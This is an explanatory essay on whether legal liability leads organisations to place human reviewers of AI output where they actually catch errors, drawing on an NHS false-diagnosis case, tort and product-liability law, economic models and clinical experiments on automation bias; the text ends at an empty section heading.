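# Does liability put human review where it catches AI errors?

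## What is human review of AI, and who is blamed for errors?

Human review of AI means that a person examines an AI system's output and can correct it or hold it back. For example, a doctor reads a summary that a program drafted, or a bank employee looks at a payment that a filter flagged. Organisations want this review because the person may notice the system's mistakes, and because the person or their employer can be held responsible for the result. Nobody can sue an AI system, because the law doesn't treat it as a person.

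In a London case, a healthy man in his mid-twenties got a letter inviting him to an eye screening for diabetics, though he had never had diabetes. Nolan (2025) reported in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* that the diabetes diagnosis came from Annie, an AI tool from the company Anima Health that summarises incoming documents for general practices. The man had been to hospital with tonsillitis at about that time, but Annie's summary recorded chest pain, likely angina and type 2 diabetes, with drug doses, and gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, Health City.

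A medical summariser checking for the practice spotted the errors and worked on a corrected version, but got distracted and saved the original. Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the NHS, called this a "one-off case of human error". Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when the software writes completely inaccurate summaries. The false record was discovered only because a nurse asked the patient about his diabetes at a routine blood test.

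Any organisation that uses AI has to decide where to put reviewers like the summariser. It may base that decision on its liability exposure, meaning the expected damages, fines or professional discipline if something goes wrong. Two claims bear on whether this puts reviewers where they can catch errors, and people often treat them as one. The placement claim is that liability determines where organisations put their reviewers. The detection claim is that reviewers in those positions miss errors.

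Either claim can be true without the other. A hospital might have a doctor do the final check purely for legal reasons and find that she catches nearly every error. A firm with no fear of lawsuits might save money by putting a reviewer where he has almost no chance of catching errors. Testing the placement claim means watching what organisations do when their liability changes, while testing the detection claim means counting how many known errors reviewers catch. The London case settles neither claim. The summariser saw the mistake, and Nolan's account mentions no lawsuit or disciplinary action, only a public statement about whose fault it was.

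### Where a person can check

A checkpoint is a point in a process where a person examines an AI system's output and can change, stop or escalate it. The summariser's desk was one. There are several others, and Annie's false record would have looked different at each.

The earliest point for human review is before the AI produces any output, when someone can check that the input data, such as a hospital letter, is legible, complete and about the right patient. This catches bad inputs, but it doesn't catch errors the program makes itself, such as reading a letter about tonsillitis and writing about angina.

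Tests before release are meant to catch that kind of fault. Testers run the system on documents whose correct summaries they already know, then decide whether it is fit to use. But rare faults are easy to miss. If a program invents a diagnosis in one document out of 1,000, a trial on 500 documents has only about a 39% chance of showing the fault. Regulators also don't demand the same testing of every product. Annie is registered as a Class I medical device, the low-risk class that also covers bandages. AI scribes, which transcribe consultations, can fall outside medical device regulation. According to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, this gives vendors an incentive to market a scribe as a passive transcriber and avoid the process that a "clinical assistant" would have to go through.

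Most people take "human in the loop" to mean review of each decision, where a reviewer sees every output before it takes effect. The reviewer often gives a sign-off, a formal approval that makes a named person answerable for the output. Rejecting or changing what the AI proposed is called an override. Noble described Annie's use as this kind of review, saying that every document needs human review before anyone files it.

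An auditor can also compare a sample of records, say fifty from last month, with the original letters. This comes too late to stop a screening invitation, but the auditor can work slowly and use the sample to estimate how often the software and its reviewers make errors, which a reviewer working through a queue never gets to do.

Appeals rely on the person affected by the decision. The London patient in effect appealed when he asked for his full records. This worked because he was young, well and sure he didn't have diabetes. The NHS employee who spoke to Nolan pointed out that many elderly or less literate patients might never know there was an issue.

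The last possibility is to monitor totals. For example, someone could track how many new diabetes diagnoses a practice records each month and investigate when the number jumps. This is unlikely to reveal a single false record, but it may reveal a repeated fault even if each record looks plausible by itself. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin proposes that both developers and the organisations that use their systems should have a legal duty to monitor them after release. Serious failures and near misses would go into a central database, much as drug side effects do in the United States.

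### How much the person can do

Two people at the same checkpoint can have very different powers. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify these powers using computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute. They model the AI as an "oracle machine", which can pause, ask an outside source (the "oracle", here the human) a question and continue with the answer. They count "real queries", which are questions where different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. The power to halt the machine doesn't count as a real query.

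With no real queries, the set-up is *trivial monitoring*. The machine's input has already fixed its output, and the person can only let it through or stop it. With exactly one real query, at the very end, the person's answer becomes the output, and Chiodo and colleagues call this *endpoint action*. With more than one, possibly with no limit set in advance, person and machine pass the work back and forth in *involved interaction*. (In the theory's own terms these are a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction.)

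Their example is a route planner. It can offer the driver one route to accept or refuse, offer several to choose from, or work with the driver from the start on when to leave, what kind of route to take and how many stops to make. Twenty yes-or-no questions are mathematically equivalent to a single choice from a list of every combination of answers, but in practice no driver could read that list, which would have just over a million entries.

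The summariser in London could rewrite Annie's text before filing it, so this was endpoint action. A reviewer who has the same screen but approves everything is doing something close to trivial monitoring, even though the design allows more. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to overlook problems the machine failed to flag, despite contrary evidence.

Chiodo and colleagues' example of trivial monitoring is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The employee at the wheel could brake or take over, but could not otherwise influence the car's decisions, and she had been given nothing to do for 19 minutes. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, misclassified her for 4.1 seconds, and warned the driver with 0.2 seconds left, which is roughly a human reaction time. The driver had been looking down for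 the last six seconds, allegedly at her phone, but the warning would have been almost useless to an attentive driver too.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where it is feasible, because each real query shows the person something of what the machine is doing. But they note that the more often person and machine alternate, the harder it becomes to say whose contribution caused the harm. A single approval at the end makes responsibility easy to trace, but leaves the reviewer facing one large black box. If that is right, an organisation that wants to be able to say clearly who approved a decision will tend towards an arrangement in which the approver sees little. Chiodo and colleagues reason from definitions and use accident reports as illustrations. Their reasoning makes the link between the placement and detection claims plausible, but they don't measure how many errors reviewers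 catch under each arrangement.

### Who can be made to pay

Very few AI cases have reached the English courts, so the best guide to the law is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026), a legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers. It isn't binding, but judges are likely to consult it.

**Negligence** is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent person in the same role would have done. All the parties can be liable for negligence. Applying the taskforce's statement to medicine in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), Clyde & Co writes that a clinician who doesn't understand the tool, or doesn't oversee its output properly, risks a finding of negligence, while one who relied on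 it reasonably has a defence even if the output was wrong. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence. Whittaker (2026), in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, writes that the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for carelessness, while the developer of a general-purpose model mostly isn't, at least for uses it could not foresee.

American courts often express reasonable care as a formula, which Htin uses. A party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. A precaution is worth only the harm it prevents, so the legal case for a human reviewer depends on the detection rate, the share of the AI's errors reaching a checkpoint that the reviewer there notices and corrects. Suppose a check costs $2 per record, and one record in 1,000 contains an error that would do $5,000 of harm.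 The expected harm is $5 per record, so skipping a check that caught every error would be negligent under the formula. If the reviewer catches only one such error in five, the check saves $1 for every $2 spent, and the formula no longer requires it. In Htin's extreme case, a hospital buys an AI because it detects patterns in scans that doctors can't, and the burden of checking it by eye "approaches infinity".

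**Strict liability** is liability for harm whether or not anyone took care. Something close to it already applies to hospitals, which owe patients a duty that they cannot delegate. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a hospital is likely to be liable for AI harm that it had a duty to prevent, even if it wasn't negligent in allowing the AI to be used.

**Product liability** is the main strict regime aimed at manufacturers. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets consumers claim for injury from a defective product without proving fault, but it probably doesn't cover pure software. The Law Commission's *Product liability* project proposes to include software and AI systems, and its consultation runs until 14 January 2027. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products that reach the market after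 8 December 2026. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), the directive's recitals treat AI developers as manufacturers.

**Regulatory fines** go to the state, and a regulator can often impose one before anybody is hurt. They fall mostly on organisations. The EU's AI Act, for example, places duties on suppliers and users of high-risk systems, including some about human oversight. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

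**Professional discipline** can restrict or end an individual's career, but licensing bodies generally have no power over the software company. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes the 2024 policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American bodies that license doctors: "The physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI". In the same policy, the Federation accepts that physicians may be unable to explain how an AI reached its recommendation.

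Medical Protection's *"Widening gulf" between AI and the law* (2026) warns that clinicians risk absorbing all legal responsibility for defective AI. Medical Protection has an interest here because it defends doctors against claims. The warning is too strong for NHS hospital staff, since the trust has its own duty and, as Medical Protection itself says, taxpayers pay. It fits clinicians in private practice better. It also fits the United States, where malpractice law generally assigns negligence to physicians and vendors have limited exposure, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026).

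Liability doesn't always encourage human review. Mishcon de Reya notes that, under the Taskforce's analysis of defamation, someone who manually reviews an AI's text before publication is more likely to count as its publisher. But Whittaker adds that several defences are unavailable for wholly AI-generated statements that no human reviewed. A cautious publisher could therefore decide for or against human review.

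### The moral crumple zone

A person can also be blamed without a court being involved. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In her account, the human operator of a complex automated system takes the moral and legal blame for its failure, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

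One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant, but still wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made it worse, but she emphasizes that they acted on wrong information from a control room that other people had designed, in a plant whose managers had put up with a recurring fault in the pipes for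 weeks.

Elish's study uses historical cases that she chose to illustrate the pattern, so it can't show how common the pattern is. She read press coverage and official reports of the accidents, and writes that her focus is "not on legal liability but rather on cultural perceptions of blame". She also gives a counterexample. When the Therac-25 radiation machine overdosed patients in the 1980s, people blamed the manufacturer, partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, and partly because the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned.

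*Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) reports on a survey of 514 American workers who read about a faulty safety procedure drafted by AI. If nobody had checked the draft and a worker was badly hurt, 56% blamed the company's leaders or its safety department, and only 9% blamed the employee who handled the document. When somebody had reviewed the draft, the share blaming leaders or the safety department fell to 39%. This is consistent with review shifting blame away from them, but the survey came from a company that sells safety equipment, and workers' answers to a questionnaire may not match how courts or newspapers assign blame.

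Accounts differ on who was held liable in the Uber case. Chiodo and colleagues write that both criminal and civil liability fell on the driver. Htin writes that prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. If Htin is right, the driver shielded the company from prosecution but not from the family's claim, and a company deciding where to put its next safety driver would have had reason to consider both risks.

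## Why might liability put reviewers in the wrong place?

A company that pays for a human reviewer can cut its legal costs in two ways. The reviewer catches some errors, so fewer people are harmed and fewer sue. And when an error gets through and somebody does sue, the company can point to the reviewer as proof that it took care, which helps its defense but doesn't prevent harm. A company that wants the lowest legal bill may therefore put its reviewer at a checkpoint that looks good in court, even if he would catch more errors somewhere else. This argument draws on the economics of accident law, which studies how the prospect of paying damages changes what people do before an accident.

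### The cheapest cost avoider

Around 1970, the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea that losses should fall on the cheapest cost avoider, the party who could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. Suppose a £10 guard on a saw prevents the same injuries as a £100 safety course for each user. If the manufacturer has to pay for the injuries, it will fit the guard. In 1972, Calabresi and Hirschoff drew on this idea in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* to argue for their own strict liability test over the formula B < P × L.

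Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that the idea assumes either party could have prevented the accident alone. That is seldom true of AI errors. A developer can retrain the model, a hospital can check the records going into it and a doctor can read what comes out, but each will stop some errors and miss others. It may also be unclear who could prevent an error most cheaply. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, show that when two parties can't tell which one a court would hold liable, both take too little care, because precautions by either one lower the risk of liability for both.

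Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that with AI the law often holds the wrong person liable. The doctor, driver or loan officer closest to the injury looks like the cheapest cost avoider because she is the most visible human involved, but she has little control over the system that produced the error. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would instead make manufacturers and deployers pay for physical injuries, regardless of fault. If Segal is right about how courts reason, a firm has a legal motive to put a visible human at the end of the process.

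### Care that a court can see

Shavell's model of accidents explains why visibility matters. Let x be what someone spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, and h the harm an accident does. Society's total cost is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care minimizes this sum. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the care and all the harm, so he faces the same total cost as society and chooses the best level. Under negligence, he pays for the harm only if his care falls below the legal standard. If the court sets the standard at the best level, he will spend exactly that much to avoid damages, since spending more gains him nothing.

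In theory both rules work. But a court applying negligence has to know what the injurer did, while under strict liability it only has to know what harm he caused. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks his rear-view mirror. No court can find this out, so it can't be part of the legal standard, and under negligence a driver who is careful in every way a court can observe has no legal reason to check the mirror. Under strict liability he does, because he pays for every crash that checking it would have prevented.

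A log may show that a named employee approved a decision at 2:32 pm, but not whether she thought about it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, makes this point about the EU's AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to override them. A regulator can observe that a firm assigned and trained someone, which Bauer calls "a poor proxy" for that ability. (Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.) Yet *Operational Agency* (2026) lists human oversight mechanisms among the concrete evidence of whether a developer took reasonable care. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of control while weakening actual control.

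Final sign-off gives a firm better evidence than most other checkpoints, because a claimant sues over one decision and sign-off produces a record of a person approving it. Checking input data produces a record about a file or a batch, perhaps from months earlier, and the firm may need an expert to explain how it relates to the claimant. This is a plausible guess about courts, and a judge could well give a firm credit for careful input checks.

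When firms are unsure what courts will decide, they spend even more on care that a court can see. In Shavell's survey, an injurer who fears that the court will underestimate his care tends to take more care than the standard requires. An AI firm might therefore add a second signature to each decision. A negligence rule also doesn't limit how much of an activity firms do. In Shavell (1980), *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, taxi drivers who take due care pay nothing for the accidents that still happen, so their fares are too low and they carry too many passengers. Similarly, a firm whose sign-off satisfies the court has no legal reason to limit how many decisions it hands to the AI.

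A similar problem arises within the firm when a manager counts a reviewer's completed sign-offs, because the count rewards speed but not care. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Teachers paid by test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill what is on the test. In another example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not his attention to detail. If both draw on the same limited effort, and the job is worthless without attention to detail, then any bonus for punctuality makes the builder put all his effort into speed. The homeowner does best to pay a flat fee, because the builder will do some careful work even without a bonus.

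The result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom's equations also cover tasks that make each other easier, and in that case rewarding the measurable task helps the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists, as one remedy, requiring reviewers to write down a reason for agreeing with the AI. They may have to read the case to do so, or they may paste in the same sentence every time.

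### A worked example

A hypothetical firm uses AI to make 100,000 decisions a year, of which 1,000 are wrong. Each wrong decision does £5,000 of harm, so the total harm is £5 million. Most victims either don't sue or settle for little, and together they recover 10% of their losses. The firm's liability exposure is therefore £500,000.

The firm can afford only one checkpoint. A person giving final sign-off would catch 10% of the errors and give the firm a partial defence that halves its liability for the rest. A person checking the input data would catch 50% of the errors but provide no defence.

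| | Final sign-off | Input check |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 100 | 500 |
| Harm prevented | £500,000 | £2,500,000 |
| Liability remaining | £225,000 | £250,000 |
| Saving in liability | £275,000 | £250,000 |
| Cost of the check | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Net gain to the firm | £75,000 | £50,000 |

The firm chooses sign-off, which catches a fifth as many errors. Only £50,000 of the saving from sign-off comes from catching errors, and the other £225,000 comes from the defence.

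If the firm already has sign-off, it won't add the input check as well. Suppose sign-off still catches 10% of the errors that reach it. Adding the input check would cut liability from £225,000 to £112,500, a saving of £112,500, but the check costs £200,000. Without sign-off, the same check would have saved the firm more than it cost. The defence has therefore made it unprofitable to prevent a further £2.25 million of harm.

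To generalise, let a be the share of errors that sign-off catches, b the share that the alternative catches, and k the share of liability that remains for each uncaught error after sign-off. Sign-off leaves the firm with k(1 − a) of its original exposure, so it saves 1 − k(1 − a). The alternative saves b. If the two cost the same, the firm picks sign-off whenever

1 − k(1 − a) > b.

In the example, the left side is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, and b is 0.5. A reviewer who caught nothing would still be better value if his signature cut liability by more than half.

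This condition doesn't depend on the size of the awards. If courts doubled every award, both savings would double and sign-off would still save more. Larger awards alone therefore don't move the reviewer, though they could justify adding a second one. At double the awards, adding the input check to sign-off would save £225,000, just enough to be worthwhile. If the checks differ in cost, larger awards can even make the reviewer's placement worse. If sign-off cost £250,000, the input check would save more after costs at today's awards, but sign-off would save more if awards more than doubled.

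Without the defence, k rises to 1, sign-off saves only £50,000, and the firm moves the reviewer to the input check. Strict liability has this effect because a firm cannot escape it by proving that it took care. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many tort scholars favour strict liability for commercial AI for a related reason, which is that opaque systems make negligence too hard to prove. He thinks the mainstream theory is biased towards strict liability, however.

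All of these numbers are invented, so the model can't show that sign-off reduces liability or that it catches fewer errors than the alternative. If both are true, the model gives a reason to believe the placement claim.

### Customers and reputation

Firms also lose business when they make mistakes, and a legal defence may not bring customers back. Suppose that each error that gets through costs the firm £62.50 in lost custom. The input check stops 400 more errors than sign-off does, so it saves £25,000 more custom, which equals sign-off's lead. If the loss per error is any greater, the firm picks the input check. This is a serious objection to the example, because £62.50 is small next to the £500 average payout per error. If the defence were stronger, so that sign-off removed 80% of the remaining liability instead of half, lost custom would have to reach £400 per error to cancel sign-off's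 lead.

Whether customers react depends on what they know. Shavell's 1980 article illustrates this with restaurants. If diners know the risk of food poisoning at each restaurant, restaurants take proper precautions even without liability, because diners avoid the dangerous ones. If diners know only the average risk, a clean kitchen brings in no extra customers, so without liability no restaurant has a reason to pay for one. AI errors are probably closer to the second case, since few patients could compare the error rates of two hospitals' software. Many victims, such as a job applicant whom an AI wrongly rejects, also aren't customers and can't take their business elsewhere.

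De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, use a formal model to show that concern for reputation can replace liability as a motive for checking AI recommendations. In the model, a professional such as an architect can profit from acting on an AI's recommendation, but doing so may harm other people. He can first pay to double-check it, which sometimes reveals a hallucination. If the architect is liable for the full harm, he checks exactly when it is worthwhile for society. If the developer is liable and the architect has little reputation to lose, he follows every favourable recommendation of a risky project without checking. But if his expected loss of reputation is larger than his profit, he may check even though the developer would pay the damages, and sometimes he checks more than he should.

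That assumes a signature doesn't also protect the firm's reputation. But in the survey of American workers that Tilo reported, respondents blamed a company's leaders and safety department less when somebody had reviewed the AI's draft.

### Misses and false alarms

The model treats a and b as fixed, but how many errors a reviewer catches depends partly on how the firm punishes mistakes. A reviewer can miss an error or raise a false alarm by stopping a correct decision. A reviewer who cares only about penalties will stop a decision when the chance that it is wrong, times the penalty for a miss, exceeds the chance that it is right, times the penalty for a false alarm.

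In the example, one decision in 100 is wrong. If the reviewer's penalty for a miss is 100 times his penalty for a false alarm, he is better off stopping every decision without reading any of them. His detection rate is then 100%, but his review does nothing to separate right decisions from wrong ones. Banks do a milder version of this when they report harmless payments for fear of a fine. If the reviewer is instead penalized mainly for stopping decisions, for instance because each stop loses a sale and annoys a manager, he will approve nearly everything. A detection rate therefore means little without the number of false alarms.

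### Errors that never come to light

When a bank's AI approves a bad loan, the bank finds out because the borrower defaults. When the AI refuses an applicant who would have repaid, she can't prove it, and the bank never learns that it lost a good customer. To find out how often this happens, the bank would have to lend to some of the people its AI refused and accept losses on those who don't repay.

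Because of hidden errors like these, the review that most reduces a firm's liability may not be the review that catches the most errors, even if sign-off provides no defence. Suppose that 800 of the firm's 1,000 errors never come to light, and that victims of the other 200 recover half their losses. The firm's exposure is still £500,000. A reviewer who caught all 800 hidden errors would save the firm nothing in damages, while one who caught ten of the visible errors would save it £25,000. The London patient's false diabetes record might have stayed hidden if a nurse hadn't asked him about it.

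When an injurer sometimes escapes liability, Shavell's survey recommends that courts multiply damages by 1/q, where q is the probability that the injurer pays. In the original example, victims recover a tenth of their losses, so damages should be ten times higher. The firm would then face the full £5 million, and it would pay for the input check as well as sign-off. But this can't work for errors that nobody ever discovers, because there is no claimant to receive the damages.

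Other errors cause obvious harm that nobody can trace to the AI. A patient may get worse because of the AI's advice, because she didn't take her medicine, or because the disease progressed. Chan shows in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* that making an AI's provider pay for the AI's faults gives the right incentives if the medical record can separate these causes. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. If the AI is 40% likely to be the cause in each of many cases, its provider pays in none of them, and a reviewer who prevented those errors wouldn't reduce what the provider pays.

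### Firms that cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it has. If the firm in the example had only £150,000 in assets, it would lose no more from an exposure of £500,000 than from one of £150,000, and neither check would be worth £200,000 to it. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental liability, and notes that compulsory insurance can help. Individual reviewers can pay even less than small firms, which is one reason to make employers liable for them.

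Insurance may bring back the original problem, though. According to Shavell, compulsory cover works well when insurers can observe a firm's precautions and set premiums to match, but it can weaken the firm's incentive to take care when they can't. An insurer that asks only whether a person signs off each decision will charge a firm less if someone does, rewarding the signature much as the court did in the example.

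### When liability and detection agree

A sign-off that catches more errors than the alternative also saves the firm more money, whether or not it provides a defence, because 1 − k(1 − a) is never less than a. There may be many jobs where the last person to see a decision is also the best placed to judge it. If both options cost the same, the firm makes the wrong choice only when the alternative catches a share of errors between a and 1 − k(1 − a), which is between 10% and 55% in the example.

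This range disappears if no check gives a defence or if every check gives the same one. If the input check also halved the remaining liability, it would save £375,000, compared with £275,000 for sign-off, and the firm would choose the checkpoint with the higher detection rate. For liability to lead to that choice, errors must also come to light about equally often whichever checkpoint could have caught them, and whoever is liable must have enough money to pay and the power to decide where the reviewer goes. A doctor who is liable for what she signs can't move her review to an earlier step if the hospital designed the process.

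Courts could also keep the defence but make it depend on the quality of the check. De Chiara and colleagues analyse a rule under which a professional escapes liability by supervising the AI, and warn that courts may need a lot of verifiable information to apply it. Their model has only one kind of check, so it leaves out the possibility that a firm will substitute a worse check that looks just as good, as real firms can. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) holds that oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can spot them and whether intervening helps, and a court would have to examine all three. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a similar rule for harms that people and AI systems cause together, in which shared fault depends on whether conditions allowed meaningful human judgment. It adds that missing evidence isn't neutral when the developer or deployer controlled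 the logs. Under such a rule, a firm that gave its reviewer eight seconds per case, or kept no record of how long she had, could expect little protection from her signature.

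## When can a reviewer see that an AI is wrong?

The detection rates in the worked example were assumptions. Real rates depend on what information the reviewer has that the AI lacks, how long she has for each case, how often the AI is wrong, how skilled she is, and whether she can act on what she finds. Researchers have also tested the popular remedy of making the reviewer form her own view before she sees the AI's answer.

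### Why reviewers defer

Automation bias can grow out of a sensible habit of deferring to a more accurate AI. Suppose an AI that sorts heart sounds into normal and abnormal is right 96% of the time, and a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the AI is right and the doctor wrong on 0.96 × 0.2 = 19.2% of recordings, while the reverse happens on only 0.04 × 0.8 = 3.2%. The AI is therefore right in six out of seven disagreements, and a doctor who always defers to it will be right more often than one who never does.

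If the AI's accuracy falls to 50%, the doctor is right in four out of five disagreements. Deferring to the AI is then a mistake, but she can't tell that from her screen.

A reviewer can settle such a disagreement with evidence that the AI lacked. The nurse in the London case could ask the patient. A doctor who has only the recording that the AI processed must rely on hearing it more accurately than the AI did. People also defer more when an output is harder to check independently, according to research reviewed in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

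### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) put people in almost exactly this position in a randomised experiment, published that November in *npj Digital Medicine* as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The paper calls the 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI that was 96% accurate, according to the instructions.

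In fact, the researchers had set the AI's recommendations by hand. The recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each recording with the picture of a different one, as an extra clue that something had gone badly wrong.

Participants got 81.45% of the recordings right in the first block and 58.33% in the last. In the two middle blocks they were more accurate than the AI, which got 60% and 50% right. But in the last three blocks they did worse than unassisted participants, who had classified the recordings before seeing the AI's recommendation. Unassisted accuracy didn't decline significantly from block to block, so harder recordings can't explain the drop.

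Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so 58.33% is also the detection rate there. In the first block, the AI made one mistake in ten and the participants made nearly two, so they must have overridden at least about a tenth of its correct answers.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants reported without a specific prompt that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Participants' confidence in their own judgment fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though their judgment was as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% made people doubt themselves instead of the AI.

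Asking participants to judge first, a technique psychologists call cognitive forcing, didn't help. The researchers had randomly assigned half of them to classify each sound before the AI's recommendation appeared, and then let them revise their answer. Overall the two groups did about equally well, but in the last block the group that judged first did worse, at 52.08% against 64.58%. The arithmetic above suggests one reason, which is that a doctor who writes down her own answer can see that she disagrees with the AI, but not which of them is right.

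Participants in the experiment had no patient to examine and no other clinical information, which made errors harder to catch than on a ward. But the AI was wrong on half of all the recordings, and a real fault would probably be harder to notice. The last block changed two things at once, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the mismatched pictures.

An auditor who knew the correct diagnoses would have found this fault quickly by counting the AI's errors. If an AI really is 96% accurate, a batch of ten contains four or more errors only about once in 2,300 batches, so the auditor would have had strong reason to suspect a fault after the second block. Most of the physicians noticed nothing even by the end. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect malfunctions at scale. In practice, though, the correct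 diagnoses may take months to emerge.

### Faulty advice from a chatbot

A trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave reviewers more means of checking the AI. In summer 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

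Physicians who got error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who got the faulty set. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If the second group matched the first on the three unaltered cases, it chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the altered ones.

The paper attributes the gap to automation bias, but the design can't establish that, because no group worked without AI. The control group had correct advice available in every case, so the gap could exist simply because correct advice helps more than wrong advice. A physician who ignored a faulty recommendation and then failed a case she would have failed anyway still widens the gap. To isolate automation bias, the trial needed to show that physicians did worse with bad advice than with none, a comparison that Schlicker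 and colleagues were able to make. The result does show that training and an average of twelve and a half minutes per case don't guarantee that reviewers will correct an AI's mistakes.

### Skill, explanations and feedback

Experienced reviewers are better at rejecting wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists did about equally well, rating 79.7% and 82.3% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, those shares fell to 19.8% and 45.5%.

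In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) also found automation bias among clinicians at every level of expertise. The 40 clinicians looked for a torn ligament in scans of 200 knees, with and without AI. The AI improved their overall performance, but automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the mistakes they made while using it. Wang and colleagues proposed hiding the AI's output in the range where it was most likely to mislead, and estimated that this would reduce automation bias by 41.7%.

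Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) have since developed the idea in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, using a second model to select which predictions to withhold. They found that this can improve joint performance, but they simulated the clinicians' decisions, so the method still needs a trial with real clinicians.

Explanations did not produce a statistically significant improvement in clinicians' accuracy in a 2023 study covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. A systematically biased AI lowered their accuracy to 61.7%, and with explanations it was 63.9%.

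*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of the older research, is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that, on average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The improvement over people alone is good news for a doctor who starts using an AI. The shortfall is more relevant to review, because it means that the pair usually didn't make full use of its stronger member's abilities.

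*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes those experiments and finds that most never told participants how their decisions had turned out. Those that did tended to have better joint results, and explanations went with better results only where participants also got this feedback. This is a comparison between different experiments, so other differences between them may explain the pattern.

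Even with feedback, reviewers can miss an AI's errors. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by Viñas and colleagues in which an AI wrongly sorted fictitious patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. In the first, the treatment worked equally well in both groups, but doctors who saw the outcomes still judged it more effective for the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive. In the second, the treatment had no effect, and the doctors didn't notice that either. Feedback probably helps most when a reviewer learns that a particular answer was wrong, and less when she has to infer the error from a series of patient outcomes.

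### Rare errors and short looks

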